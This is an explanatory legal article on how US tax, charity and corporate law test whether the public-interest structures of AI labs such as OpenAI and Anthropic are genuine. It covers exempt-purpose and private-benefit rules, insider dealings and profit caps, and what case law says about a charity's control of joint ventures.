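# How courts and regulators test whether an AI lab's public-interest form is genuine

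## The legal forms AI labs use and what "genuine" means in law

Several companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken legal forms that commit them, at least on paper, to the public interest. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation under a charitable foundation. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Executives at both companies have cited these forms as a reason to believe that commercial pressure will not override their missions. US officials and judges can check parts of that claim under tax, charity, corporate, copyright and consumer law.

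A company's mission statement is a poor guide to its legal obligations. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds nearly the same promise in each, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It concludes that all three companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. Even if that conclusion is right, the legal consequences differ between the companies, because a promise that can bind a charity may have little force in an ordinary corporation. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, and its directors owe humanity no special legal duty.

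### The forms

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders with a right to its profits. It can sell products, run a surplus and pay good salaries, but it may not distribute profits to founders, directors or other insiders, and its donors give up any claim to a return. Its directors must serve the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. OpenAI's certificate committed it to the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz recount in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024).

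After a state registers a nonprofit corporation, the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separately decides whether its purposes are charitable, scientific, educational or similar. If they are, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts it from federal income tax. In return, its assets must stay permanently dedicated to such purposes. A Delaware charity's certificate of incorporation must provide that, if the charity dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts will go to another such charity or to a government for public purposes. OpenAI applied for exemption in September 2016, according to Beaty (2024), *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*.

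A charity may also own or control a for-profit subsidiary, which can take money from investors and give its staff equity. Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, explained the appeal in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). Startup investors lose money on most of their investments and need a few very large gains to make up for it, and sought-after engineers can get equity elsewhere. A pure nonprofit can offer such gains or equity only with great difficulty, if at all.

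OpenAI invented the term "capped-profit company", which does not appear in any statute. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. In law the new entity was a limited partnership whose contracts limited investors' returns and assigned any excess to the nonprofit. Its public-interest features therefore depended on those contracts and on the nonprofit's control.

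A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders, owes income tax and may pay dividends like any other business, but its directors have different duties. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's PBCs, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A charity's directors must instead put the charitable purpose first.

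The term "public benefit corporation" is ambiguous in California, where a "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a common legal form for a charity and has no shareholders. An organisation described as a public benefit corporation could therefore be a company that can pay dividends or a charity that cannot. The abbreviation PBC normally refers to the for-profit kind.

The last form is a trust that elects directors. Trustees ordinarily hold property for other people or for a stated purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a trust whose property is a special class of shares with the power to elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic remains a PBC, and the trust changes only who chooses its board.

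### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI has used almost all of these forms. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. Their concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Google was then the only company openly trying to build AGI. According to Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Frazier and colleagues, the founders thought the technology was too important for a company with shareholders to own. Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), but by 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion.

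The capped-profit company followed on 11 March 2019, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all of the staff threatened to quit, and the board took him back within days. Aprill and colleagues argue that if the directors feared they could no longer supervise Altman, in dismissing him they did what a charity's directors should do. Weiss thinks the affair showed that Altman and the company's investors will hold some control however its governing documents allocate board seats.

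On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors wanted conventional equity at the scale of funding it now needed. Former employees, academics and others objected in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged the attorneys general (chief law officers) of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

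On 5 May 2025, OpenAI reversed course and announced that its nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, and its profit caps would be removed.

The 2025 recapitalization closed on 28 October, after OpenAI accepted the two states' conditions that became the restructuring agreements. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and at closing held 26% of its equity, worth about $130 billion; Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report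 that the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, with $167 billion.

### Anthropic, xAI and LAION

Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats before the planned stock-market listing in November 2026.

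Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's counterpart to the PBC. The company gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Few people seem to have noticed. A year later, Altman's letter to OpenAI's staff still cited xAI as an AI lab with the PBC form, and so did Fortune (2025). The company merged with Musk's rocket maker SpaceX in early 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI.

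LAION is a German nonprofit association that publishes free datasets of image links and captions, which developers have used to train image generators. Its legal form matters mainly in copyright law, where nonprofit research can qualify for exceptions that a company would not.

### Five questions in place of one test

No American statute defines a "genuine" public-interest organisation, and no court applies a single test for one. Each body of law has its own test, evidence and penalties, and a lab can pass one test while failing another. Together, courts and regulators ask five questions.

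1. What purpose do the governing documents fix? The evidence is the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws, and any trust agreement or investor contract. This is usually the easiest question to answer, provided the documents are public. Anthropic's trust agreement is not.

2. What does the organisation actually do? Here budgets, products and board minutes count for more than the charter. A charity may change its plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that OpenAI's changes raised no problem so long as it reported them on its annual tax returns, which it had done. The new activities must still serve an exempt purpose.

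3. Who gains? Salaries, share grants, loans and supply contracts all matter, and so does the price. Steinberg expected regulators to defer to a board's judgment in many cases, unless its members stood to profit from the decision.

4. Who controls it? Investigators look for the power to appoint and dismiss directors, to approve major transactions and to stop a product. They may also have to ask whether the people who hold those powers could use them, which was the difficulty in November 2023.

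5. Who may complain? Even a clear breach has no legal consequence until someone with the right to act on it does so.

Reading a lab's charter and reading its contracts can lead to very different conclusions about whether its public-interest form is genuine. Suppose a nonprofit lab's charter dedicates it to safe AI for all humanity, forbids dividends and leaves any remaining assets to charity on dissolution. The lab earns $100 million a year from licensing its models and spends $60 million on research. It pays the other $40 million to two companies that its founders own, for computing that any other supplier would provide for $20 million. Someone who read only the charter would approve of the lab, which has never paid a dividend, but someone who read the contracts would find that the founders were taking $20 million a year out of a charity.

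If the founders' companies had instead charged the market price, and directors with no stake in them had compared bids before signing, the arrangement might well have been lawful. The founders would still have received money from the lab under the same charter. The two cases differ in the price and in how the board reached its decision, neither of which appears in the charter.

### Who may bring a claim

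Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. A person who sues must ordinarily show an injury of their own, which is difficult when the organisation's beneficiary is humanity. Everyone has an interest in whether an AI lab keeps its promise to benefit humanity, but hardly anyone suffers the kind of individual loss that gives them standing. Without this restriction, any member of the public could sue any charity, and charities would spend their donations defending themselves against people who merely disagreed with them. But the restriction also means that the people the mission is meant to protect have to rely on someone else to enforce it.

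The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and can take directors to court for neglecting it or negotiate with the charity. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta of California reported that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Few cases get that much attention, and Aprill and colleagues doubted that state and federal regulators, with their depleted budgets, could weigh in effectively on OpenAI. The IRS can withdraw a charity's exemption or penalise insiders who take too much from it. But it considers whether the organisation still deserves its tax treatment, which is a narrower question than whether it has kept a promise about AI safety.

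Hedley told Frazier and colleagues in May 2025 that only shareholders, not attorneys general, can sue a PBC for failing to balance profit and purpose, and that no one had ever held a PBC to account on that ground. Shareholders have little reason to sue a company for favouring them too much, unless they care more about the mission than the return, as the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to.

Other parties occasionally sue. A donor may sue if a gift came with conditions, and Musk has sued to hold OpenAI to its founding mission. A competitor may have a claim if false statements cost it business. Standing is seldom the obstacle in copyright cases, because a photographer whose pictures appear in a dataset has an ordinary injury. State officials can also act against a company that deceives the public, whatever its legal form. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging in *It's the Golden State,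 not the Wild West* (2026) that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Each legal form has its own enforcers, so a change of form can remove one of them. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 plan was about this. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business, so the attorneys general could reach the business through the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that under the December 2024 plan, only shareholders would have had any recourse if the PBC had grossly disregarded the mission. The October 2025 arrangement falls between the two. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors misuse or neglect the powers the Foundation kept, including those to choose OpenAI Group's board and to halt a model's release. For most other business decisions,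 OpenAI Group's directors need only weigh the mission against profit.

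## Federal tax law: exempt purpose and private benefit

The federal government first examined OpenAI's public-interest form in 2016, when the new nonprofit applied to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status. The IRS granted it on 3 November, about two months after the application, according to OpenAI's charity registration form (OpenAI, 2017). The exemption has no expiry date, but the IRS can revoke it if an organisation no longer meets all four conditions: the organizational test, the operational test, the ban on private inurement and the limit on private benefit.

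### The organizational test

The organizational test covers only the founding document. Treasury regulations require the certificate of incorporation to limit the organisation to exempt purposes, give it no power to do substantial work outside them, and dedicate its assets to exempt purposes if it dissolves.

OpenAI has little trouble meeting this requirement. As a Delaware charity it had to include the dissolution clause, and Not For Private Gain cites language in OpenAI's articles that rules out "the private gain of any person". But any founder can copy such clauses from a template, so most disputes over exemption concern conduct.

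### The operational test and commercial activity

Section 501(c)(3) exempts organisations that operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court interpreted matching wording in a Social Security tax exemption. The Bureau warned the public about fraud and taught merchants honest practices, and it claimed the exemption as an educational body. The Court found that it also worked to promote a profitable business community, and held that one substantial non-exempt purpose defeats an exemption however many exempt purposes accompany it. Under the Treasury regulations, a charity must engage primarily in exempt activities, and no more than an insubstantial part of its work may serve anything else. Neither the Court nor the regulations gave a percentage.

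An organisation can have an exempt purpose and still sell things. Universities charge tuition and museums run shops, and the regulations allow a charity to run even a large business if the business furthers its exempt purpose. Almost every charity says that its business does this, so courts look at how the business operates. In *B.S.W. Group v. Commissioner* (1978), the Tax Court, which hears federal tax disputes, refused exemption to a company that planned to sell consulting services to small rural nonprofits. Its customers were charitable, but it competed with commercial consultants, set its fees to make a profit and sought no donations. In *Airlie Foundation v. IRS* (2003), a federal court upheld the IRS's decision to revoke the exemption of a conference centre in Virginia. The centre gave some nonprofits a discount, but it also competed with commercial venues, spent heavily on advertising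 and earned substantial income from weddings.

Large profits alone do not show that an organization lacks an exempt purpose. In *Presbyterian and Reformed Publishing v. Commissioner* (1984), a federal appeals court restored the exemption of a religious publisher that had kept doing the same work as its books began to sell very well.

OpenAI's current activities are quite different from those it described in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI expected to build a game-playing agent and a housework robot. It told the IRS that it would release its research regularly, share its software under open-source licences and enter no joint ventures with for-profit organisations. It did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also promised to make its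 research available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis, a phrase from the Treasury regulations, under which research counts as serving the public interest if anyone can have the results on equal terms.

Hetzner (2024) observed in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* that by 2024 OpenAI was publishing less and had signed exclusive deals with commercial partners. Its business looks commercial under the factors in *B.S.W. Group* and *Airlie*. It competes with Google and Meta and charges for its best products. Donations have almost disappeared, and OpenAI reported only $4,433 in contributions on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

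OpenAI argues that its products are how it now carries out its mission. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that the best way to do so was through products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers wrote that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT and argued that a lab without capital would fall behind companies that had no duty to humanity. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Hetzner that commerce and charity can coexist as long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence. He thought this was probably one reason nobody had heard of the IRS challenging OpenAI.

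The defence is weak because it has no obvious limit. If the mission requires leading the field, and leading the field requires ever more revenue, any commercial decision can pass as charitable. Since 1950, Congress has rejected the simpler argument that a business is exempt merely because all its profits go to charity. OpenAI would have to show that selling AI is itself a way of spreading its benefits safely. Evidence that it gave up revenue by delaying or withholding a product would help it more than evidence that many people use its products.

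The legal form of a lab's business may matter more than any of this, because a partnership's activities generally count as its partners' own for tax purposes, while a corporation's do not count as its shareholders'. From 2019 to October 2025 OpenAI's business was in a partnership, so the IRS could have treated running ChatGPT as the nonprofit's own activity. The business is now in a corporation, OpenAI Group, so the IRS would ordinarily look only at what the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, does itself. On that view it is a conventional grant-making charity, which in 2024 had one employee and spent $7.8 million, $7.6 million of it on grants.

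The rule for corporations has an exception for a parent that runs its subsidiary's daily affairs so closely that the subsidiary is merely its instrument. For federal tax purposes, the OpenAI Foundation is therefore safer if it stays out of OpenAI Group's daily affairs, but the states' restructuring agreements depend on the Foundation actually controlling OpenAI Group.

### Private inurement and private benefit

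A charity can pass the operational test and still lose its exemption if its earnings pass to insiders. This is called private inurement, and the ban on it has no exception for small amounts. Reasonable salaries and fair prices for goods are not inurement, because the charity gets equal value in return.

Private benefit can go to anyone, not only an organisation's insiders. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court held that a school for political campaign workers failed the operational test because it served the Republican Party's private interests to more than an incidental degree. The school taught real skills and paid nothing improper to its insiders, but it had grown out of a party training programme, and its known graduates went to work for Republican candidates and committees.

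A private benefit is incidental if it is an unavoidable by-product of charitable work and small compared with the public benefit. The IRS's standard example is a charity that cleans up a public lake. The cleanup raises the value of the houses on the shore, but this is unavoidable, and the public gains far more than the homeowners do.

It can be hard to tell whether a supplier with a lot of power over a charity is an insider. In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), a professional fundraiser's campaign brought in almost $29 million but left the charity with about $2 million. The Tax Court treated the fundraiser as an insider. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a bad bargain with an outsider is not inurement, but it sent the case back for the Tax Court to consider private benefit.

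In April 2025 a group of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations told the state's attorney general that OpenAI was violating its exempt status because employees and investors had captured charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a letter that private benefits to employees and investors do not by themselves amount to inurement. They said OpenAI could not hire staff without giving them a financial interest, and that an independent valuation showed the nonprofit had received fair value for the assets it moved into the capped-profit company in 2019.

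They also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports their case only in showing that a charity may own a profitable technology company. Mozilla's foundation owns all of that company, so no outside shareholder takes a share of the profits. At OpenAI, people and companies other than the Foundation held about 74% of the equity when the 2025 recapitalization closed.

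That percentage does not prove excessive private benefit either, since investors paid for their shares and engineers worked for theirs. Under the lake analogy, OpenAI has a good argument that some private gain was unavoidable, because nobody was going to donate the billions it needed. OpenAI would have a much harder time showing that gains on this scale are small beside the public benefit. No court has decided how to weigh a benefit to humanity against several hundred billion dollars of private equity.

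### The excess-benefit tax

Until 1996 the IRS had few options when an insider took too much from a charity, apart from revoking the charity's exemption, which punished the charity for the insider's conduct. Congress then added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the insider on the excess benefit, meaning the difference between what the charity gave and what it received. The section applies to anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the five years before the transaction, to their relatives, and to companies in which such people hold more than 35%.

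The imaginary lab in the previous section paid its founders' companies $40 million for computing worth $20 million, so the excess benefit is $20 million.

- The founders and their companies owe an initial tax of 25%, or $5 million.
- They must also correct the transaction, which means returning the $20 million to the lab with interest.
- If they do not correct it in time, they owe a further 200%, or $40 million, which brings the tax to $45 million.
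- Directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10%. That would be $2 million, but the law caps their joint liability at $20,000 for each transaction.

Because the cap is low, a director who approves a friend's contract risks very little. The founders risk far more and have a strong reason to repay early.

The IRS must presume that a price was fair if directors with no stake in the deal approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time. It can rebut the presumption only with evidence of its own. In the example it would have that evidence, since other suppliers charged half as much. In most cases the value is less certain. The IRS pursued the Caracci family in Mississippi over the transfer of nonprofit home-care agencies to companies the family owned, and in 2002 the Tax Court found an excess benefit of about $5 million. An appeals court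 threw the case out four years later because of errors in the IRS's valuation.

OpenAI's nonprofit looks careful on its 2024 tax return. It reported no excess-benefit transactions and no business dealings with insiders. It had a written conflict-of-interest policy and required annual disclosure. It said that independent people had used comparable data to set its chief executive's pay, but answered "No" when asked the same about its other officers. Sam Altman received nothing from the nonprofit and $65,638 from related organisations, plus about $48,000 in other compensation, which is very little for the head of such a company.

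### OpenAI's dealings with its insiders' companies

A small salary is weak evidence against private benefit if an executive's wealth comes from other sources. QOSHE's *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman's Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026) puts Altman's net worth at about $3.5 billion, all of it in stakes in other companies. Several of those companies do business with OpenAI, and a securities filing and the evidence in Musk's lawsuit made the details public in 2026.

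The largest deal is with Cerebras, an AI chip maker. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after settling terms with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* names Ilya Sutskever as a fourth investor. He had left OpenAI's board by then, but the five-year rule in section 4958 would still cover him.

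The other dealings are less advanced or less well documented. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that Altman had proposed a $500 million OpenAI investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion company into which he had put $375 million in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. The *Report Card* estimates Altman's stake at about $1.7 billion and says that OpenAI was also negotiating to buy power from Helion. It counts about nine OpenAI business partners in which Altman held stakes, worth more than $2 billion in total. It also objects that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, another OpenAI business partner.

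In a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI called the Cerebras holdings "evidence of self-dealing." The coalition asked whether OpenAI had followed its own disclosure policy and the approval procedure California law requires when a charity's director has a financial interest in a deal.

OpenAI's fullest public defence of its governance, the May 2025 letter, predates the Cerebras contract. It describes a majority-independent board, a strengthened conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The Committee understood that the board had also set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving Altman and others, but noted that OpenAI had disclosed no details. Those details matter under section 4958 because OpenAI would qualify for the presumption of reasonableness if directors without Cerebras shares compared offers and recorded why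 they chose Cerebras.

Even without that record, the IRS would have a difficult case. OpenAI's business buys the chips, not the Foundation. The regulations cover benefits that a charity provides through a corporation it controls, and they define control as owning more than half the stock by vote or value. The Foundation held 26% by value but appoints every director, so the first argument would probably be about whether that power of appointment counts as control "by vote". In its 2024 return, OpenAI described the nonprofit as controlling the for-profit entities, but answered "No" to the question of whether it had a controlled entity under a neighbouring provision with a similar ownership threshold.

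The IRS would also have to prove that the price was too high and trace the excess to an insider. Suppose OpenAI had overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion and one executive owned 1% of Cerebras. The executive's share of the excess would be roughly $10 million, and the initial tax on it would be $2.5 million. If the price was fair, there would be no excess benefit, even though a $20 billion order can greatly raise the value of a supplier's shares.

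Helion presents the same difficulty. An investment of $500 million at a $35 billion valuation buys about 1.4% of the company. If Helion was really worth a sixth of that, OpenAI would have received shares worth about $83 million. If investors would have accepted the $35 billion valuation anyway, OpenAI did not overpay. The critics' main complaint is that executives can use OpenAI's money and reputation to raise the value of what they own. Section 4958 applies to that only when OpenAI receives less value than it gives. The broader limit on private benefit could apply, but its only direct penalty is loss of the tax exemption.

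### Public charity or private foundation

The OpenAI Foundation would face much stricter rules on insiders if it were a private foundation, which in tax law is a 501(c)(3) organisation without broad public support or another basis for public charity status. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that the Foundation is still a public charity, though some commentators thought it had become a private foundation when it changed its name.

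A charity generally qualifies as a public charity if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public or government. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support. Interest and dividends count towards the total but not the public share. On its 2024 return, OpenAI's nonprofit reported $8.87 million in total support from 2020 to 2024. Of that, $7.69 million (86.75%) was gifts, all of which it counted as public support.

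The Foundation's $167 billion in assets do not count in this calculation, because the test measures income and excludes gains from selling investments, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars of shares without affecting its ratio. Dividends do count, and if gifts stayed the same, about $15.4 million of investment income over five years would lower the ratio to one third. A dividend of 0.01% of the value of its shares would come close to that amount. A charity just below one third can still qualify under a more flexible test, and the IRS sometimes lets a charity exclude an unusual gift, as it did in a ruling described in Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026).

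An organisation that fails the public support test does not lose its tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 202419022* (2024), the IRS reclassified a charity as a private foundation because its money came mostly from investments and insiders, but left its 501(c)(3) status in place. Reclassification would still be a drastic change for the OpenAI Foundation.

| Rule | Public charity | Private foundation | What it would mean for the OpenAI Foundation |
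|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payout | No minimum | About 5% of investment assets | Up to about $8.4 billion a year |
| Business holdings | No fixed limit | Usually 20% of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares | Pressure to sell shares or give up votes in OpenAI Group |
| Dealings with insiders | Lawful at a fair price | Mostly unlawful at any price | A near-ban on deals with directors, or with companies in which insiders own more than 35% |
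| Tax on investment income | None | 1.39% | $13.9 million on each $1 billion |

The payout rule has attracted the most attention. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the Foundation is exempt from it. According to Slashdot, the Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. Giving has since risen. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, which is still well short of the rule's 5% a year. If the rule applied, the Foundation could argue that its OpenAI shares serve its mission directly and should not count as investments. That would reduce the required payout and might also avoid the limit on business holdings.

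Reclassification as a private foundation could work against the critics who want it. The limit on business holdings, which exists to stop families from using foundations to control companies, could force a charity to sell the stake through which it is supposed to control an AI lab. The ban on insider dealings would also probably not cover Cerebras, unless OpenAI's insiders together owned more than 35% of it.

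### Who can enforce the tax rules

Only the IRS can revoke a federal exemption. Members of the public can complain to the IRS but cannot make it act, and the Supreme Court has largely prevented them from suing over another organization's exemption. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep charitable status while offering poor people little beyond emergency care. The Court held that the patients lacked standing because it was unclear whether the hospitals would treat them if the IRS changed its policy. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), Black parents argued that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. The Court found the link between the exemptions and their own children's schooling too remote to give them standing.

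Someone who fears unsafe AI would have even more trouble with the same problem, because they would have to show that ending the exemption would probably reduce the danger to them. State officials also tend to leave the question to the federal government. When Musk asked to sue on California's behalf in 2025, the attorney general's office refused and described the tax issues as a matter for the IRS, as OpenAI noted in its letter.

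No IRS challenge to OpenAI's exemption is publicly known, but this is weak evidence of the agency's view because the law forbids it to disclose an audit. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for a briefing and for all documents on conflicts of interest since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. His stated concern was whether charitable money was inflating the value of companies in which executives had a stake. The Committee can demand evidence and propose legislation, but it cannot tax anyone or revoke an exemption.

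The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that six Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to examine Altman's dealings. The *Report Card* puts the number at ten. The attorneys general were worried about pension funds and small investors who would own OpenAI shares after a stock-market listing, a securities concern that has little to do with charity.

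If the IRS revoked the exemption, the Foundation would owe income tax and its donors would lose their deductions, leaving less money for charitable work. OpenAI Group already pays tax as an ordinary company and would carry on as before. The IRS could not replace a director, cancel the Cerebras contract or stop the release of a dangerous model. The Foundation's assets would remain subject to state charity law, and anyone who wanted them used for the original mission would still need a state attorney general to act.

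## Capped profits and joint ventures with investors

From 2019 to October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit and its private investors were partners in the same business, so the nonprofit's tax exemption depended on who ran that business and how much the investors could take from it. OpenAI's best-known limit on what investors could take was the profit cap.

### How the cap worked

In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business and the limited partners put in money. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their money and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds.

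In an example from TechCrunch, the cap on a $10 million investment would have no effect until the investor had received $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If the $10 million had bought a right to 1% of OpenAI's profits, OpenAI would have had to pay out $100 billion in total before this investor reached the cap.

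Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements about the later terms, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in single digits. It concludes that OpenAI tended to negotiate caps with investors, which is different from being a "capped-profit company".

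The actual figures came out in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement entitled Microsoft to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times what it put in. OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion to satisfy every capped claim, including the nonprofit's own claim of $6.08 billion. The nonprofit would receive everything above $275 billion. If OpenAI had paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received its $6.08 billion plus the $25 billion excess, for a total of about $31 billion, or roughly a tenth of the payout.

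The caps were also due to rise. From 2025, the amount owed to Microsoft was to grow by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. If the whole $275 billion had grown at that rate and OpenAI had paid nothing out in the meantime, the amount due to others ahead of the nonprofit would have doubled to $550 billion in less than four years.

The cap also did not cover what an investor earned as OpenAI's supplier. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed the court exhibits, quotes a July 2019 email from Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer. Hood noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing, which had no cap.

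### The control test

No statute defines a capped-profit company, so the IRS or a court would have judged OpenAI's partnership by the rules for any joint venture between a charity and private investors. Those rules do not require a cap on profits. The IRS or court would examine whether the charity controls the venture well enough to keep it serving the charitable purpose, and whether the investors get more than a reasonable return. Jill Horwitz told Beaty that when the two sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority.

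The rules for joint ventures with investors began with *Plumstead Theatre Society v. Commissioner* (1980). The society, a nonprofit, was co-producing a play and ran short of money before it opened. It raised its share of the costs by selling interests in the production to two individuals and a company, who became limited partners with the society as general partner. The IRS objected, but the Tax Court ruled for the society because the investors had paid a fair price, the society did not have to repay them out of its other funds, and they had no control over how the society operated.

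Being a general partner does not help a charity with no real authority qualify for tax exemption. In *Housing Pioneers v. Commissioner* (1993), a nonprofit joined existing housing partnerships as a general partner with a 1% share so that the other partners could benefit from its tax breaks. It had no management responsibilities, and the Tax Court held that it did not qualify for exemption.

By the 1990s, nonprofits were putting entire hospitals into ventures with for-profit chains. The IRS explained its position in *Revenue Ruling 98-15* (1998), which compares two hypothetical hospitals. In each case, a nonprofit and a chain jointly own the company that runs the hospital, in proportion to what each contributed. Each nonprofit plans to spend its profits on health care for people who cannot afford it.

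The nonprofit that kept its exemption chose three of the company's five directors. The governing documents required the directors to put the community's health ahead of profit, and this duty was enforceable under state law. An unrelated firm managed the hospital under a five-year contract, renewable only if both sides agreed.

The nonprofit that lost its exemption chose three of six directors, so it could not start anything new without the vote of a director appointed by the chain. The documents imposed no duty to serve the whole community. A subsidiary of the chain managed the hospital and could renew its own contract, and the two top executives had previously worked for the chain. The IRS noted that the nonprofit's directors would depend on the subsidiary and these executives for most of their information.

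The Tax Court followed similar reasoning in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999). A nonprofit and a for-profit company each appointed two of the four managing directors of a partnership that controlled a surgery centre in California. An affiliate of the company managed the centre for 6% of its revenue, under a contract of at least 15 years that only the affiliate could extend. The centre gave no free care to the poor, and nothing obliged it to put charity before profit.

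The court rejected two of the nonprofit's arguments, and both matter for OpenAI. The first was that the nonprofit had used its votes to block several of the company's proposals, including one for surgery with overnight stays. The court answered that a veto let it stop new services but not change how the centre treated patients or set prices. The second was that the nonprofit had made a good deal, putting in about 37% of the partnership's capital and receiving 46% of the profits. This argument failed because the nonprofit had given up control of its only activity to people who had no duty to put charity first.

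The written terms were better in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003). St. David's, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, had contributed its hospitals to a partnership with the national chain HCA. The agreement required the hospitals to serve the community, and St. David's could dissolve the partnership in some circumstances. But it appointed only half the board, and an HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals. A judge ruled for St. David's without a trial. The appeals court sent the case back, and The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2003) reported that the judges had questioned how much control St. David's had and whether it could really dissolve the partnership. One obstacle to dissolving it was a clause barring both partners from competing in Austin for two years afterward, which would have hurt a local hospital group far more than a national chain. A jury found for St. David's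 in 2004.

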